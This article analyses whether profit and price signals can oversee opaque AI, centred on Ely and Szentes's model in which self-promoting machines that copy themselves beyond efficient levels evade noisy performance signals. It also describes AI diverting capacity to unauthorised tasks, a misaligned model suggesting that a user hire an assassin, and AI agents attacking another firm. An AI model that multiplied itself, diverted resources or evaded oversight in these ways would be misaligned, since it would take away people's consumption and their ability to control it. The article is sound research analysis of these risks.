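# Market-based oversight of AI systems through economic performance signals

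## Judging a machine by the results of the firm that uses it

Market-based oversight of AI is the idea that people who cannot read an AI system's internal design can still judge it by the profit, output and prices of the firms that use it. If buyers pay less for systems associated with poor results, firms should gradually stop using those systems, without anyone having to find out what was wrong inside them. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea in a model economy where machines build other machines, and found that even very accurate signals may fail to keep wasteful machines out.

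The idea is attractive because inspecting AI systems directly works badly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to how companies build these systems. A large language model has hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts automatically. Further training then pushes the model towards outputs that earn a high reward, but the reward never fully describes what the designer wants, just as no contract covers every case. They cite a model that researchers had trained to write security holes into code. It then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before that training.

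Suppose two warehouses in the same town each rent a fleet of picking robots, and neither manager knows how the software decides which shelf a robot visits next. The machine is the robots together with the AI software that directs them. Each warehouse is a deploying firm, and the developer is the company that trained and sells the software. Both warehouses pay $40,000 a month in rent. After all its bills, the first warehouse makes a profit of $30,000 a month and the second makes $5,000.

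The manager of the second warehouse can infer from that gap that her rival's machine is probably worth more than her own in a warehouse like hers. If the machine accounts for the whole gap, she should be willing to pay up to $25,000 a month extra for it. She cannot tell why it does better, whether it would do better in a cold store, or whether the next software update will undo the advantage. Even that first inference requires that the warehouses have similar staff, sites and customers, that the comparison cover enough months for luck to even out, and that the software stay the same throughout.

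### From a signal to the removal of a machine

Four things have to happen before a difference in profit drives a bad machine out of use, and each of them can fail.

1. Somebody observes a performance signal, an economic result such as profit, output or sales that carries information about the machine. Accounts may come late, leave out costs or swing with chance.
2. Somebody attributes the result, which means working out how much of it is due to the machine rather than to people, other capital or luck. The attribution is wrong if the first warehouse simply has a better night shift.
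3. The machine's price moves. This takes transparency, which is a matter of how well buyers can tell one machine's software from another's before they pay. If the two systems look alike to buyers, both rent for the same amount however differently they perform.
4. Firms use more of one machine and less of the other. A long lease can stop them, and so can a workforce trained on the old system or a developer without competitors.

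The signals arise at three levels. The number of orders each robot picks per hour is closely tied to the software but only loosely to what customers pay for. The deploying firm's profit reflects customer payments and all costs, so it also depends on the night shift, the building's lease and the sales team. A developer's revenue or share price reflects many customers and often many products, so a strong year for the developer may be weak evidence about any one system.

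Ely and Szentes avoid most of this difficulty by assuming that a firm is a single unit of hardware plus the electricity it uses. The firm's output is then the machine's output, so there is no attribution problem. Real warehouses are not this simple, so if market discipline fails in the model, it fails under fairly favorable conditions.

### Profit, price and the losses outside the accounts

Profit is revenue minus the cost of everything a firm uses, and economists count what the owner's money and time could have earned elsewhere as part of that cost. A competitive price is one that no single firm can influence and at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. An economy is in competitive equilibrium when every market clears in this way and no firm can gain by changing its plan at the going prices.

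Free entry adds a further condition. If warehouses make a profit, more people open warehouses and the extra competition eats the profit away; if they make losses, some close. In equilibrium, profit is zero. Ely and Szentes write this out for an economy without AI. A firm buys one unit of hardware at price *p* and *e* units of electricity at price *w* each, and produces *f(e)* units of output. It can turn *h* of these into new hardware and sells the rest as consumption goods at a price of 1. Its profit is

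*f(e)* − *h* + *ph* − *p* − *we*.

In equilibrium, each firm makes one unit of hardware to replace what it used, and hardware also costs 1. Setting profit to zero gives *f(e)* − 1 = *we*, so whatever the firm produces beyond replacing its hardware pays for electricity.

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, reaches a similar condition from the opposite direction, starting with a planner who wants to maximise the market value of what people consume. He reviews the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich's theorem that a production plan meets the first-order condition for an optimum if and only if there are prices for the intermediate goods at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

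Profit is informative about a machine's quality only while prices are still adjusting to that quality. After that, the machine's price is the better guide. Suppose the developer of the better system rents it to anyone for $40,000 a month. New warehouses open with that system until competition has cut each warehouse's income from storage fees by $30,000 a month. The first warehouse now breaks even. The second loses $25,000 a month and will keep its own system only if its rent falls to $15,000. Once it does, both warehouses report zero profit, and someone who compared only their profits would conclude that the systems were equally good, even though one rents for $40,000 and the other for $15,000.

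A low price alone doesn't take a machine out of use either, because at $15,000 the second manager has no reason to switch. The worse machine disappears only if building and maintaining another one costs more than $15,000, so that nobody replaces it when it wears out.

The costs discussed so far fall on people inside the firm. An external harm is a loss that falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts. If the better system earns its extra $25,000 by sending lorries past a housing estate all night, the accounts will record the $25,000 but not the residents' lost sleep.

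External harm can also be a shared risk, as in the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026). In this model, machines may divert capacity to tasks their owners did not authorise. The more capacity machines divert across the economy, the higher the probability *q* of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Firms calculate wages and profits before that loss. Owners consider their own exposure to the event, but each firm is too small to change *q* noticeably, so each treats *q* as given and none pays for the risk it creates for the others. A diverting machine earns its owner less, because the diverted capacity produces nothing the owner can sell. The profit figure reflects that forgone output but not the machine's contribution to *q*. Pinter cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of AI agents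 imposing costs on other firms.

### Selection without understanding

Economists argued about selection by results long before anyone applied it to software. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) held that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their owners believed they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller chose wisely. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, without any traveller changing route.

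This is reassuring for a buyer of AI systems, because good results can identify good machines even if nobody knows why they are good. But Alchian also stressed that success can come from luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss falls back to level with the other player. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A long run of success therefore proves nothing until one knows how many players started. Five excellent years are weak evidence that a machine is good if several thousand firms were trying out machines at the time, and rather better evidence if only six were.

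He also doubted that a single firm could find the best course by trial and error. The firm would have to compare its result with what the alternatives would have brought, and it can't do that when its environment is changing. In practice, he thought, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. The second manager might therefore rent her rival's system when she should have copied the night shift.

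*The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) uses the same mechanism to support a stronger claim, that economists may treat businesses as if they maximised returns. Friedman argued that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to match the informed maximisation of returns and loses resources when it does not. He answered the complaint that businessmen do not and cannot calculate this way by saying it was largely irrelevant unless the critic had a hypothesis that predicted better.

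The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary logics of strategy and organization calls Alchian's claim much milder than Friedman's. Friedman's use of selection requires that survivors come close to the optimum. For Alchian, survival shows only that a firm did better than its actual competitors; he compares it to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. If every picking system on the market wastes a third of its robots' time and a new one wastes a quarter, the new one will earn a premium and spread. Its success doesn't show that wasting a quarter is acceptable, or that anybody has looked for something better.

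Sidney Winter's early objection, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and the debate around it, was that selection works only if successful behaviour persists and spreads. A firm that makes money by accident may not repeat what it did, and other firms cannot learn a method that nobody intended. Weak competition also puts less pressure on firms to improve. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which Winter later wrote with Richard Nelson, drops the focus on equilibrium and simulates firms that follow fixed decision rules and search for new ones, with the most profitable firms tending to drive out the rest. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may outlast its profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit, if this costs them more than it costs the firm itself.

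Winter's worry about copying seems to apply less to machines than to firms. A firm's good habits depend on people, who leave and forget, whereas software can be copied almost perfectly. Ely and Szentes assume that each machine uploads its own code onto any hardware it produces, with an occasional error. Selection among machines therefore has the inheritance that selection among firms lacked. But a bad trait is copied as faithfully as a good one, and spreads if it helps the machine multiply.

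### What Ely and Szentes propose, and what they mean by efficient

The software in Ely and Szentes's model only decides how to divide a firm's output between new machines and goods for people to consume. People still control the electricity, so they can limit or cut off a machine's power, but they cannot predict its choices even if they can read its code. They can imperfectly observe the profit or output of the firm that uses it. Ely and Szentes suggest that buyers could use such information to price the machines that firm produces and so eliminate inefficient ones. They regard this as the most relevant case in practice.

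They raise the proposal to test it, and find that suitable prices keep wasteful machines in check when transparency is perfect, but that small deviations can spread when the signal has any error. Their formal test also uses a narrower signal than the profits they discuss as motivation, since buyers see only a noisy count of how many machines the seller's machine produced.

In this argument, the efficient amount of hardware is the amount that leaves people the most to consume. With the supply of electricity fixed at one unit, *H* units of hardware produce *F(H, 1)* units of output, of which *H* must go to replace the hardware. People consume the remainder, *F(H, 1)* − *H*, which is largest when one more unit of hardware would add just enough output to replace itself. A machine is inefficient if it leaves people with less to consume than they could have had, for instance because it makes too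 many copies of itself.

Consumption is a defensible measure, with known faults. McAllester likens purchases to votes on what the economy should produce, but notes that rich people have more votes. Purchases can also fail to match what people want when AI systems make them. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices still reflect what people want if markets are large and the systems' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the systems share a bias, or a third party manipulates them, prices may not.

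The quantity *F(H, 1)* − *H* leaves out parts of safety, since it has no term for accidents, stolen data or harm to people who buy nothing from the firm. A machine could therefore maximise it and still be dangerous, and a very safe machine that picks orders slowly would count as inefficient. Even if market prices removed every machine that is inefficient in Ely and Szentes's sense, dangerous machines that produce what people want to buy would remain in use.

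## How prices remove wasteful machines when buyers can tell machines apart

In Ely and Szentes's model, prices can remove a wasteful machine if buyers can identify its software before they pay. If buyers cannot identify it at all, the machine multiplies, and in the only stable outcome people consume nothing. The model's economy is small enough to describe with a few numbers.

### An economy in which machines build machines

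In Ely and Szentes's model, hardware lasts for one round of production, and a single consumption good represents everything people buy for themselves. People own the firms and the electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit regardless of price, because natural resources are limited.

Suppose that a firm's single unit of hardware, run on *e* units of electricity, has an output of

*f(e)* = 4*e*/(1 + *e*).

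This illustrative formula does not come from the paper. A third of a unit of electricity gives an output of 1, a whole unit gives 2, and no amount gives as much as 4. The paper assumes that the first small amount of electricity is infinitely productive, but in this formula it yields only four units of output per unit of electricity. The difference affects how a firm treats a very cheap machine, but it doesn't change any of the results.

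If *H* machines share the one unit of electricity equally, they produce 4*H*/(*H* + 1) in total.

| Machines | Total output | Needed for replacement | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient economy has one machine and one unit of electricity, though it could equally have a million of each. Electricity costs 1 per unit, which is the rate at which a little more of it would add to output. The firm earns 1 from consumption goods, spends 1 on electricity and makes no profit. The economy can sustain at most three machines, and they use up everything they make.

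A single number, *h*, describes the machine's software. The machine turns its first *h* units of output into copies of itself and the rest into consumption goods. A machine with *h* = 1 makes one copy to replace itself before it makes consumption goods. A machine with *h* = 1.5 is self-promoting, meaning it turns more output into copies of itself than efficient production requires. With one unit of electricity, it makes one and a half copies and half a unit of consumption goods.

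The manager controls the electricity, which Ely and Szentes regard as close to the best case for humans, but she can't change *h* even when she understands the software perfectly. *h* also doesn't respond to prices or the electricity supply. Ely and Szentes made it a fixed number for simplicity and expect the main results to hold without that assumption, since a machine with a more complex strategy would have more ways to spread. The description literally fits robots that build robots, but they also have in mind companies that use AI to train AI and, more loosely, any automated production that helps AI spread.

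The test of stability comes from biology. It starts with a competitive equilibrium in which all machines have the same software. A copying error then alters a few machines, too few to affect any price. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such altered machines can multiply faster than the existing ones. Since the hardware market clears, each existing machine leaves exactly one copy, so an altered machine invades if it and its descendants keep leaving more than one copy each.

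These proofs date from January 2024. Ely presented the work with the same abstract at the University of Oxford's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025), and Pinter cites a version dated 10 December 2025.

### A separate price for each kind of machine

If buyers understand the software completely, machines with *h* = 1 and *h* = 1.5 are different goods, and each has its own price. Ely and Szentes prove that every competitive equilibrium of such an economy is efficient.

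The proof starts from the hardware market, which clears only if each machine in use makes exactly one copy. Either the software calls for one copy, or it calls for more but the machine gets so little electricity that it can make only one. In the second case there are no consumption goods. A firm can sell the copy for what it paid for the machine, but it has nothing left to pay for electricity, so electricity must be free. Anyone could then buy a machine with *h* = 1, run it on a whole unit of free electricity, recover the machine's price by selling the copy, and keep one unit of consumption goods as profit. Equilibrium rules out such a profit, so firms must be using machines with *h* = 1, and they buy the efficient amount of electricity for them at the going price.

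This result applies the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, that competitive equilibria are efficient under certain conditions, to an economy of machines. The proof depends on the buyer being able to order a machine with *h* = 1 and get one.

Efficiency does not guarantee stability. To get stability, Ely and Szentes need a particular list of prices, in which machines with *h* of 1 or less cost 1 and machines with *h* above 1 cost nothing. Suppose a copying error leaves a firm with a machine whose *h* is 1.5. Running it on one unit of electricity, as other firms run theirs, produces 1.5 worthless copies and consumption goods worth 0.5. The electricity costs 1, so the firm loses 0.5. Using less electricity doesn't help. With up to 0.6 units, the machine makes only copies, so the firm loses the whole electricity bill. The firm's best choice is to leave the machine unplugged and lose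 nothing. The machine then makes no copies, and its line ends.

The same reasoning covers every *h* above 1. At the equilibrium price of electricity, a firm's output minus its electricity bill cannot exceed 1. If a machine makes more than one copy, the firm puts more than 1 unit of its output into things nobody will pay for, so it makes a loss that it could have avoided by switching the machine off.

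Machines with *h* below 1 disappear even though firms are willing to run them. With *h* = 0.8, a machine makes copies worth 0.8 and consumption goods worth 1.2, which together exactly cover the cost of the machine and its electricity. But a thousand such machines leave only 800 copies, which in turn leave 640.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that there are prices that stabilise the efficient economy, but not that a market will arrive at them. Ely and Szentes give an example of a price list that fails, in which every machine costs 1 whatever its software.

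This is also an equilibrium, with the same output, consumption and electricity price. The firm with the self-promoting machine gets 1.5 for its copies and 0.5 for its consumption goods, and pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity. It breaks even, so it has no reason to cut the power. Each altered machine makes 1.5 copies per generation, so one machine has about 58 descendants after ten generations. Buyers could tell the two kinds of machine apart, but they pay the same for both.

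The two price lists differ only in the prices of machines that nobody makes in equilibrium. Someone studying the efficient economy could not tell which list was in force until a self-promoting machine came up for sale.

There is some reason to expect the lower price, though the argument goes beyond what Ely and Szentes prove. A machine with *h* = 1.5 turns electricity worth 1 into consumption goods worth 0.5. Its price can stay at 1 only if each buyer expects the next one to pay 1 for the copies, as in a chain letter. If the price slips to 0.8, a firm that buys the machine and sells the copies at 0.8 each loses 0.1. Buyers lose money at every price between 0 and 1, so they should not buy until the price has fallen to zero. The model does not specify how prices move between equilibria.

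A firm that already has such a machine will keep running it at prices where a buyer would refuse it, because the firm does not have to pay for the machine again. If copies sell for 0.8, running the machine brings in 1.2 from copies and 0.5 from consumption goods, while the electricity costs 1. The firm runs the machine at full power until the price of a copy falls to 0.36. Below that, the firm cuts the electricity so far that the machine makes less than one copy, and below 0.25 it switches the machine off. Under the paper's assumption about the first small amount of electricity, the firm would switch the machine off only at a price of zero.

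Machines that deviate less must sell for even lower prices before their owners shut them down. A machine with *h* = 1.1 makes consumption goods worth 0.9 from electricity worth 1, so a small income from copies makes it worth running. Its owner cuts the power only when copies sell for less than about 0.09. To stop this machine from multiplying, its price must fall almost to scrap value, even though it wastes only a little. The price must therefore drop sharply just above *h* = 1, but noisy signals make it hard to tell which side of that boundary a machine is on.

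The transparent case is therefore weaker support for market oversight than it first seems. Traders who know the software can price machines correctly, but they must still price a nearly efficient machine close to zero before its owner has made many copies.

### One price for every machine

At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines sell at one price *p*. A manager has to choose how much electricity to supply without knowing which kind of machine she has. Ely and Szentes show that this economy has two kinds of equilibrium.

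The efficient outcome is still one of them. Each firm makes one copy and sells it for what its machine cost, so the revenue and the cost cancel and *p* can take any value.

In the other kind of equilibrium, machines produce only machines. The example economy then has three machines, each with a third of the electricity and an output of 1, which is just enough to replace it. Machines and electricity are both free. In the transparent economy, someone could break this equilibrium by ordering a machine with *h* = 1. Here she can only order "a machine", so she gets the kind that everyone else uses. In equilibrium its *h* is 4, which is more than it could produce with any amount of electricity, so it never makes consumption goods. If *h* were 3, she could give the machine more than three units of free electricity and sell whatever it made after its third copy. With *h* = 4, extra electricity only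 gives her more worthless copies.

Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but it is no longer the only one, and it is not stable.

The instability appears when the machine with *h* = 1.5 is put back into the efficient economy. Its manager can't distinguish it from any other machine, so she gives it the usual unit of electricity. It makes 1.5 copies, and their managers give each the same amount. After two generations there are 2.25 machines for each one that the error altered, and after three there are 3.375. The value of *p* makes no difference, because even if machines cost nothing, no manager knows which one to unplug.

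The machine-only economy is stable against every small alteration. Any altered machine gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces 1 unit of output, so it can make at most one copy of itself. If its *h* is 1.5, it replaces itself and stays as rare as it was. If its *h* is 0.5, it makes half a copy and half a unit of consumption goods, so selection removes the only kind of software that would still give people something to consume.

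People still control the electricity, but by this stage that control is of little use to them. If they switched off two of the three machines, the third would get the whole unit of electricity, produce 2 units of output and turn all of it into copies.

The proof shows which equilibria can withstand a few altered machines, but it does not trace the path from the efficient economy to the machine-only one. Once self-promoting machines are common, they affect prices, so the calculation for a few machines no longer applies. Raising *h* from 1.5 to 4 would also require further copying errors.

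The model also doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. With *h* = 1.01, altered machines need about 41 generations to increase by half. If each generation of hardware lasted three years, that would take more than a century, and someone might well find another way to detect the problem by then. There would be much less time if people could copy the software onto existing hardware.

### Objections to the set-up

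In October 2023, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed the attempt in Ely and Szentes's first draft to model such fears, and suggested several changes. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. The post argued that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing.

The model already has some of this effect, because the electricity does not double. Output per machine falls from 2 to 1 as the number of machines rises from one to three. Steeper costs would lower the maximum number of machines, but they would prevent the invasion only if they took effect while altered machines were still rare and were high enough to hold each one to a single copy. Costs that rise with the total number of machines would take effect too late to prevent it.

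The post also proposed a wider range of contracts between people and machines. According to the post, people in the draft could only destroy a deviant machine if they detected it. In the transparent case of the 2024 version, the firm takes the less drastic step of withholding electricity because the price of copies is low. A contract would require a machine that responds to rewards, and a machine with a fixed *h* does not.

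In Pinter's model, AI systems respond to market prices. Each system values both its firm's profit and a proxy score, a measured achievement that the owner would not reward apart from profit. Prices change how it divides its capacity between the two but not its objective. In Ely and Szentes, prices do not change how a given machine behaves and affect only which machines are copied. Pinter's model probably fits real AI systems better over a few months, when a firm mostly works with the systems it has, but copying matters more over several generations of hardware and software.

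A third suggestion was to let deviant machines reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than people. To some extent they already do, because all machines compete for the same unit of electricity. But all machines in an equilibrium are alike, and the model has no second type that could avoid being crowded out.

### What the firm's profit reveals

A buyer who cannot read software might still understand a firm's accounts. If self-promoting machines made the firms that built them unprofitable, she could avoid machines from loss-making firms, and the economy would no longer be opaque.

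The example makes this easy to check. Take the efficient economy with one common price *p* for all machines. A firm whose machine has *h* = 1.5 sells consumption goods for 0.5 and copies for 1.5*p*. It pays *p* for its machine and 1 for electricity. Its profit is therefore

0.5 + 1.5*p* − *p* − 1 = −0.5 + 0.5*p*.

A firm with an efficient machine makes zero profit at any *p*.

| | *h* = 1 | *h* = 1.5 |
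|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2 | 2 |
| Copies | 1 | 1.5 |
| Consumption goods | 1 | 0.5 |
| Profit if machines cost 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Profit if machines cost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit if machines cost 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a price of 1, the two firms make the same profit, although one gives people half as much to consume. This is the natural price to consider because hardware costs 1 in the economy without AI, and the output that goes into each copy would have sold for 1 as consumption goods. At a price of 2, the self-promoting machine is more profitable, so a buyer who chose machines by their firms' profits would choose it.

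The problem is circular. The firm loses the full 0.5 only if its copies sell for nothing, and buyers will refuse to pay for those particular copies only if they already know what they are. Profit exposes the machine once the market values its copies correctly, but the buyer wanted the profit figure in order to set that value.

If the common price *p* happens to be 0.6, the firm with the self-promoting machine loses 0.2 while others break even, and a buyer could learn something from the difference without already knowing about the software. But *p* can be 1 or higher in the black-box economy, because the efficient equilibrium is compatible with any machine price. A buyer who doesn't know how the market price compares with the true value of a copy cannot tell whether a high profit is a good or bad sign.

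Total output is no better as a signal, because both machines produce 2. They differ in how they divide that output, which a physical count shows at any price. This may be why Ely and Szentes based their formal test on a count of machines rather than on profit.

For a real company, the equivalent would be to separate sales to final customers from sales of equipment and software to other firms that use them to make more equipment and software. An ordinary profit figure adds the two together. The problem remains if the company keeps the new machines and its accountant values them at the market price, because any error in that price also appears in the accounts.

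## Why noisy performance signals can let small deviations spread

An exact count of the machines a firm has built would expose a self-promoting machine. But Ely and Szentes prove that machines that deviate a little can still multiply in the efficient economy, however small the error in the count, and that people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium. The proof in their January 2024 version doesn't specify how long this takes. It can take a very long time if the error is small, and the result depends on assumptions about the noise, the buyers and the copying that may not hold.

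### A count with an error in it

Before paying for a machine, a buyer sees a public signal about the firm that built it:

*S* = *n* + *X*.

Here *n* is the number of copies the firm's machine made, and *X* is a random error between −*a* and *a*. A smaller *a* means a more accurate signal. *G(x)* is the probability that the error is at most *x*, and *g(x)* is its density, which is higher where errors are more common.

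A robot can't build 1.01 robots, so it helps to treat a plant with 1,000 robots, all running the same software, as one machine. This doesn't change the model, because returns to scale are constant. An efficient plant builds 1,000 robots to replace its own, and a plant with *h* = 1.01 builds 1,010. If *a* is 0.1, the published count can be up to 100 robots too high or too low.

In the efficient equilibrium, every plant builds exactly 1,000 robots, so buyers attribute any differences among counts from 900 to 1,100 to counting error and pay the same price across that range. A count outside the range can't come from an efficient plant. The model leaves open what buyers believe about robots from a plant with such a count, so those robots may sell for nothing.

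A count is more informative than the profit and output figures that motivate the model. In the example economy, efficient and deviant machines have the same total output, and a deviant's profit is (*p* − 1)(*h* − 1) if all machines sell at a price *p*. At a price of 0.6, a deviation changes profit by only 0.4 times as much as it changes the count, so an error in profit hides a deviation 2.5 times as large as the same error in the count would.

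### Why the smallest deviations get through

A deviant's count stays in range if the error is no larger than 1 + *a* − *h*, which has probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*). When that happens, buyers take its copies for ordinary machines and give them the usual electricity. For the other case, Ely and Szentes assume the worst that could befall the deviant's line, which is that all its copies are destroyed. If only the survivors count, each deviant still leaves on average at least

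*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

copies per generation. Existing machines leave exactly one each, so deviants spread if this number exceeds 1 for some *h*.

At *h* = 1 it equals 1. Its slope is

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* · *g*(1 + *a* − *h*),

and as *h* comes down to 1, the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches *g(a)*, the density at the largest possible error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous. Errors larger than *a* never occur, so the density must already have fallen to zero at *a*. The slope is therefore 1, and a machine with *h* just above 1 leaves more than one surviving copy.

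The number of extra copies grows in proportion to the deviation. The chance of detection grows much more slowly at first, because a slightly high count falls out of range only when the error is close to its maximum, which is rare.

Suppose that each count is the difference between two stocktakes, each equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 50 robots. The difference can be wrong by up to 100, but only if both stocktakes are far off in opposite directions, so the combined error has a triangular density that peaks at zero. If a plant builds 1,000(1 + *δ*) robots, the chance that its count is too high is *δ*²/(2*a*²), for *δ* up to *a*. Halving the deviation therefore halves the gain but cuts the risk to a quarter. The table applies the formula to *a* = 0.1. The stocktakes and the numbers are not from the paper.

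| Robots built by a plant of 1,000 | Chance that the count exceeds 1,100 | Average number left if buyers destroy them whenever it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | 0.1% | 1,004 |
| 1,010 | 0.5% | 1,005 |
| 1,020 | 2% | 1,000 (just under) |
| 1,050 | 12.5% | 919 |
| 1,100 | 50% | 550 |

The signal works well against large deviations. A plant that builds 10 per cent too many robots loses them half the time, and its line soon dies out, but a plant that builds 1 per cent too many gains ten robots and loses about five.

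As when buyers know nothing about the software, the machine-only economy stays stable because no machine in it gets enough electricity to make more than one copy. The published counts would average 1,000 robots per plant, as in the efficient economy, so someone who watched only those counts could not tell whether people were consuming half of all output or none of it.

### How long it would take

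With the triangular error, the growth bound is close to 1 + *δ* − *δ*²/2*a*². It is highest, at about 1 + *a*²/2 per generation, when *δ* is about *a*².

At *a* = 0.1, the best deviation is 1%, and the number of deviants doubles in about 140 generations. At *a* = 0.01, the best deviation is 0.01%, and doubling takes about 14,000 generations. If a generation of hardware lasts three years, these doubling times are about 420 and 42,000 years. Even at *a* = 0.1, deviants that start as one machine in a million need about twenty doublings to become as common as the rest.

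A signal ten times as accurate makes this invasion a hundred times slower, so the theorem is less paradoxical than it sounds. Perfect signals can keep the economy efficient and nearly perfect signals cannot, but if the error is small enough, an unstable economy would still last beyond the lifetime of anyone who cares about it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also models selection among types of AI. Several of its results assume that the AI population already consists of the fastest-growing type in each human generation. Its appendix calls this an approximation, because selection may take many human generations if that type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The accuracy of the approximation also depends on how many AI generations fit into a human one. The deviants in Ely and Szentes start out rare and, when signals are good, have a tiny advantage, so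 selection in their favor would be slow.

The bound could also be much too low, since it assumes that buyers destroy every machine with a suspicious count. They would often earn more by running it. Suppose machines with normal counts sell for 1, and a buyer gets one with a suspicious count for free. She fears that it only makes copies of itself. She can still give it a third of a unit of electricity, which costs a third, to make a single copy. The copy has a new, normal count, so she sells it for 1 and makes a profit of two thirds.

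The price depends only on the most recent count, so a bad count stops affecting it after one generation. If buyers behave this way, a plant that builds 1,100 robots no longer loses half of them. Its line grows more slowly after a bad count, but it still grows by about 6.6 per cent per generation on average and doubles in about eleven generations. The estimate of 140 generations above assumes strict buyers, and the spread could be much faster with lenient ones.

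The theorem also does not describe how the economy gets from the first deviants to zero consumption. Suppose that machines with *h* = 1.01, a deviation of one per cent, have replaced all the others in the example economy. If every machine runs and they share the electricity equally, their number grows by one per cent per generation. After about 110 generations there are nearly three times as many machines, and each has only enough electricity to make copies, so consumption is zero.

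But if owners can scrap surplus machines at no cost, they can discard one per cent in each generation, leaving people to consume 0.99 instead of 1. Consumption then falls further only as more copying errors raise *h*, to 0.60 at *h* = 1.5 and to zero at *h* = 4. Ely and Szentes note that free scrapping would leave their analysis qualitatively the same. It could still determine whether people face a sudden collapse or a decline they have time to notice.

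### When the shape of the noise matters

The proof depends on extreme errors being rare. If every error up to 100 robots were equally likely, a plant that builds 1,010 robots would exceed the limit five per cent of the time rather than 0.5 per cent, and in the worst case it would keep 960 on average. The risk and the gain would both grow in proportion to the deviation, but the risk would grow faster.

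For a uniform error, the density is 1/(2*a*) up to the edge, so the slope of the bound at *h* = 1 is 1 − 1/(2*a*). If *a* is below one half, the slope is negative and the bound stays under 1 for every deviation. The proof then no longer shows that deviants spread. It doesn't show that the efficient economy is stable either, because deviants could still grow faster when the lower bound is below 1.

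Whether the efficient economy is stable depends on prices and beliefs. Machines can sell for any price in the efficient equilibrium, including zero. Suppose they sell for zero, and buyers assume that a machine with an out-of-range count makes only copies. Its copies would be worthless, so buyers leave it unplugged. Every line with *h* above 1 then shrinks, and the efficient economy is stable despite the noise. If machines sell for 1, buyers run the suspicious ones for the reason given above, and deviants spread even under uniform noise. Ely and Szentes say their results don't depend on what buyers believe about impossible counts, which is true for the continuous densities they assume, but not here.

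Their claim that no precision short of perfection is enough therefore depends on how the error behaves at its limit. For example, a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations has a small jump in density at each end. The bound still shows that deviants spread if the standard deviation is more than about 4.4 robots per thousand, but below that the jump is large enough that the proof fails. Errors that add up from many small sources usually become rarer towards the extremes, so the continuous case is reasonable to study, but a few years of data are not enough to check the density of the very largest errors.

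### Buyers who never suspect anything

The paper also allows the error to have no upper limit, as with an ordinary bell curve. An efficient plant could then get any count, so buyers treat all counts alike, as if there were no signal. With a standard deviation of ten robots, a plant that built 1,500 would get a count about fifty standard deviations too high for an efficient plant, and buyers would still attribute it to error.

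They do so because in equilibrium they are certain that no deviants exist. A buyer with even a slight suspicion would reason differently. Suppose she thinks that one plant in a million builds 1,053 robots instead of 1,000. If the counts have a standard deviation of ten robots, she would conclude from about half of the counts at such plants that the plant was probably a deviant.

Smaller deviations are harder to catch in this way. If the suspected plants build 1,020 robots, she needs a count of about 1,079, which they almost never produce. But she should grow more suspicious as such plants become more common. If buyers know how common they are and scrap a plant's robots whenever it is more likely than not to be deviant, the spread stops once about one plant in 450 deviates. For plants that build 1,001 robots, the spread would stop only once roughly two plants in five deviate.

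These figures optimistically assume that buyers know which deviation to look for. Still, they suggest that instability need not lead to disaster. The theorem shows that a few deviants can multiply while buyers ignore them, but not that they keep multiplying once buyers know about them.

### Keeping records for longer

The buyers in the model look at each machine's own count but not at the counts of its ancestors. Suppose that buyers could look up the counts of all its ancestors too.

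With the triangular error at *a* = 0.1, a single count has a standard deviation of about 41 robots, which hides an excess of ten. The average of 150 counts has a standard deviation of only 3.3, so the excess stands out by three standard deviations. If buyers have been strict, the line has roughly doubled in the meantime. The same is true of more accurate signals. At *a* = 0.01, buyers need 15,000 generations of records to find the best deviation, but the line again only doubles in that time. Buyers who keep records can therefore detect the fastest-growing deviants by the time they have roughly doubled. With thousands of lines to check, buyers would want a stricter test to avoid false alarms, but even a test at five standard deviations would find the line when it had grown about eightfold.

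Smaller deviations can still escape detection when records are pooled. A plant that builds 1,001 robots needs 15,000 generations to stand out at *a* = 0.1, and by then its line could have grown more than a millionfold. The theorem's logic therefore still holds, but successful deviations must be smaller and spread more slowly. If a generation lasts three years, the threat would take tens of thousands of years to develop rather than centuries.

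Buyers might be able to detect a deviation within one generation. People in the model cannot predict a machine's choices from its code, but they can compare two pieces of code without understanding either. If 10,000 plants run identical software, buyers can average their robot counts, and an average excess of ten robots will stand out by more than twenty standard deviations. Buyers could also refuse any copy whose code differs from a version they trust, which would stop a copying error at the first sale, however noisy the signals were.

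This seems to me the most practical answer to the model as written, but it blocks improvements as well as errors. It doesn't help if the trusted version was wasteful from the start, or if a developer changes the software on purpose. And if systems keep learning after delivery, their code may soon differ from one system to the next.

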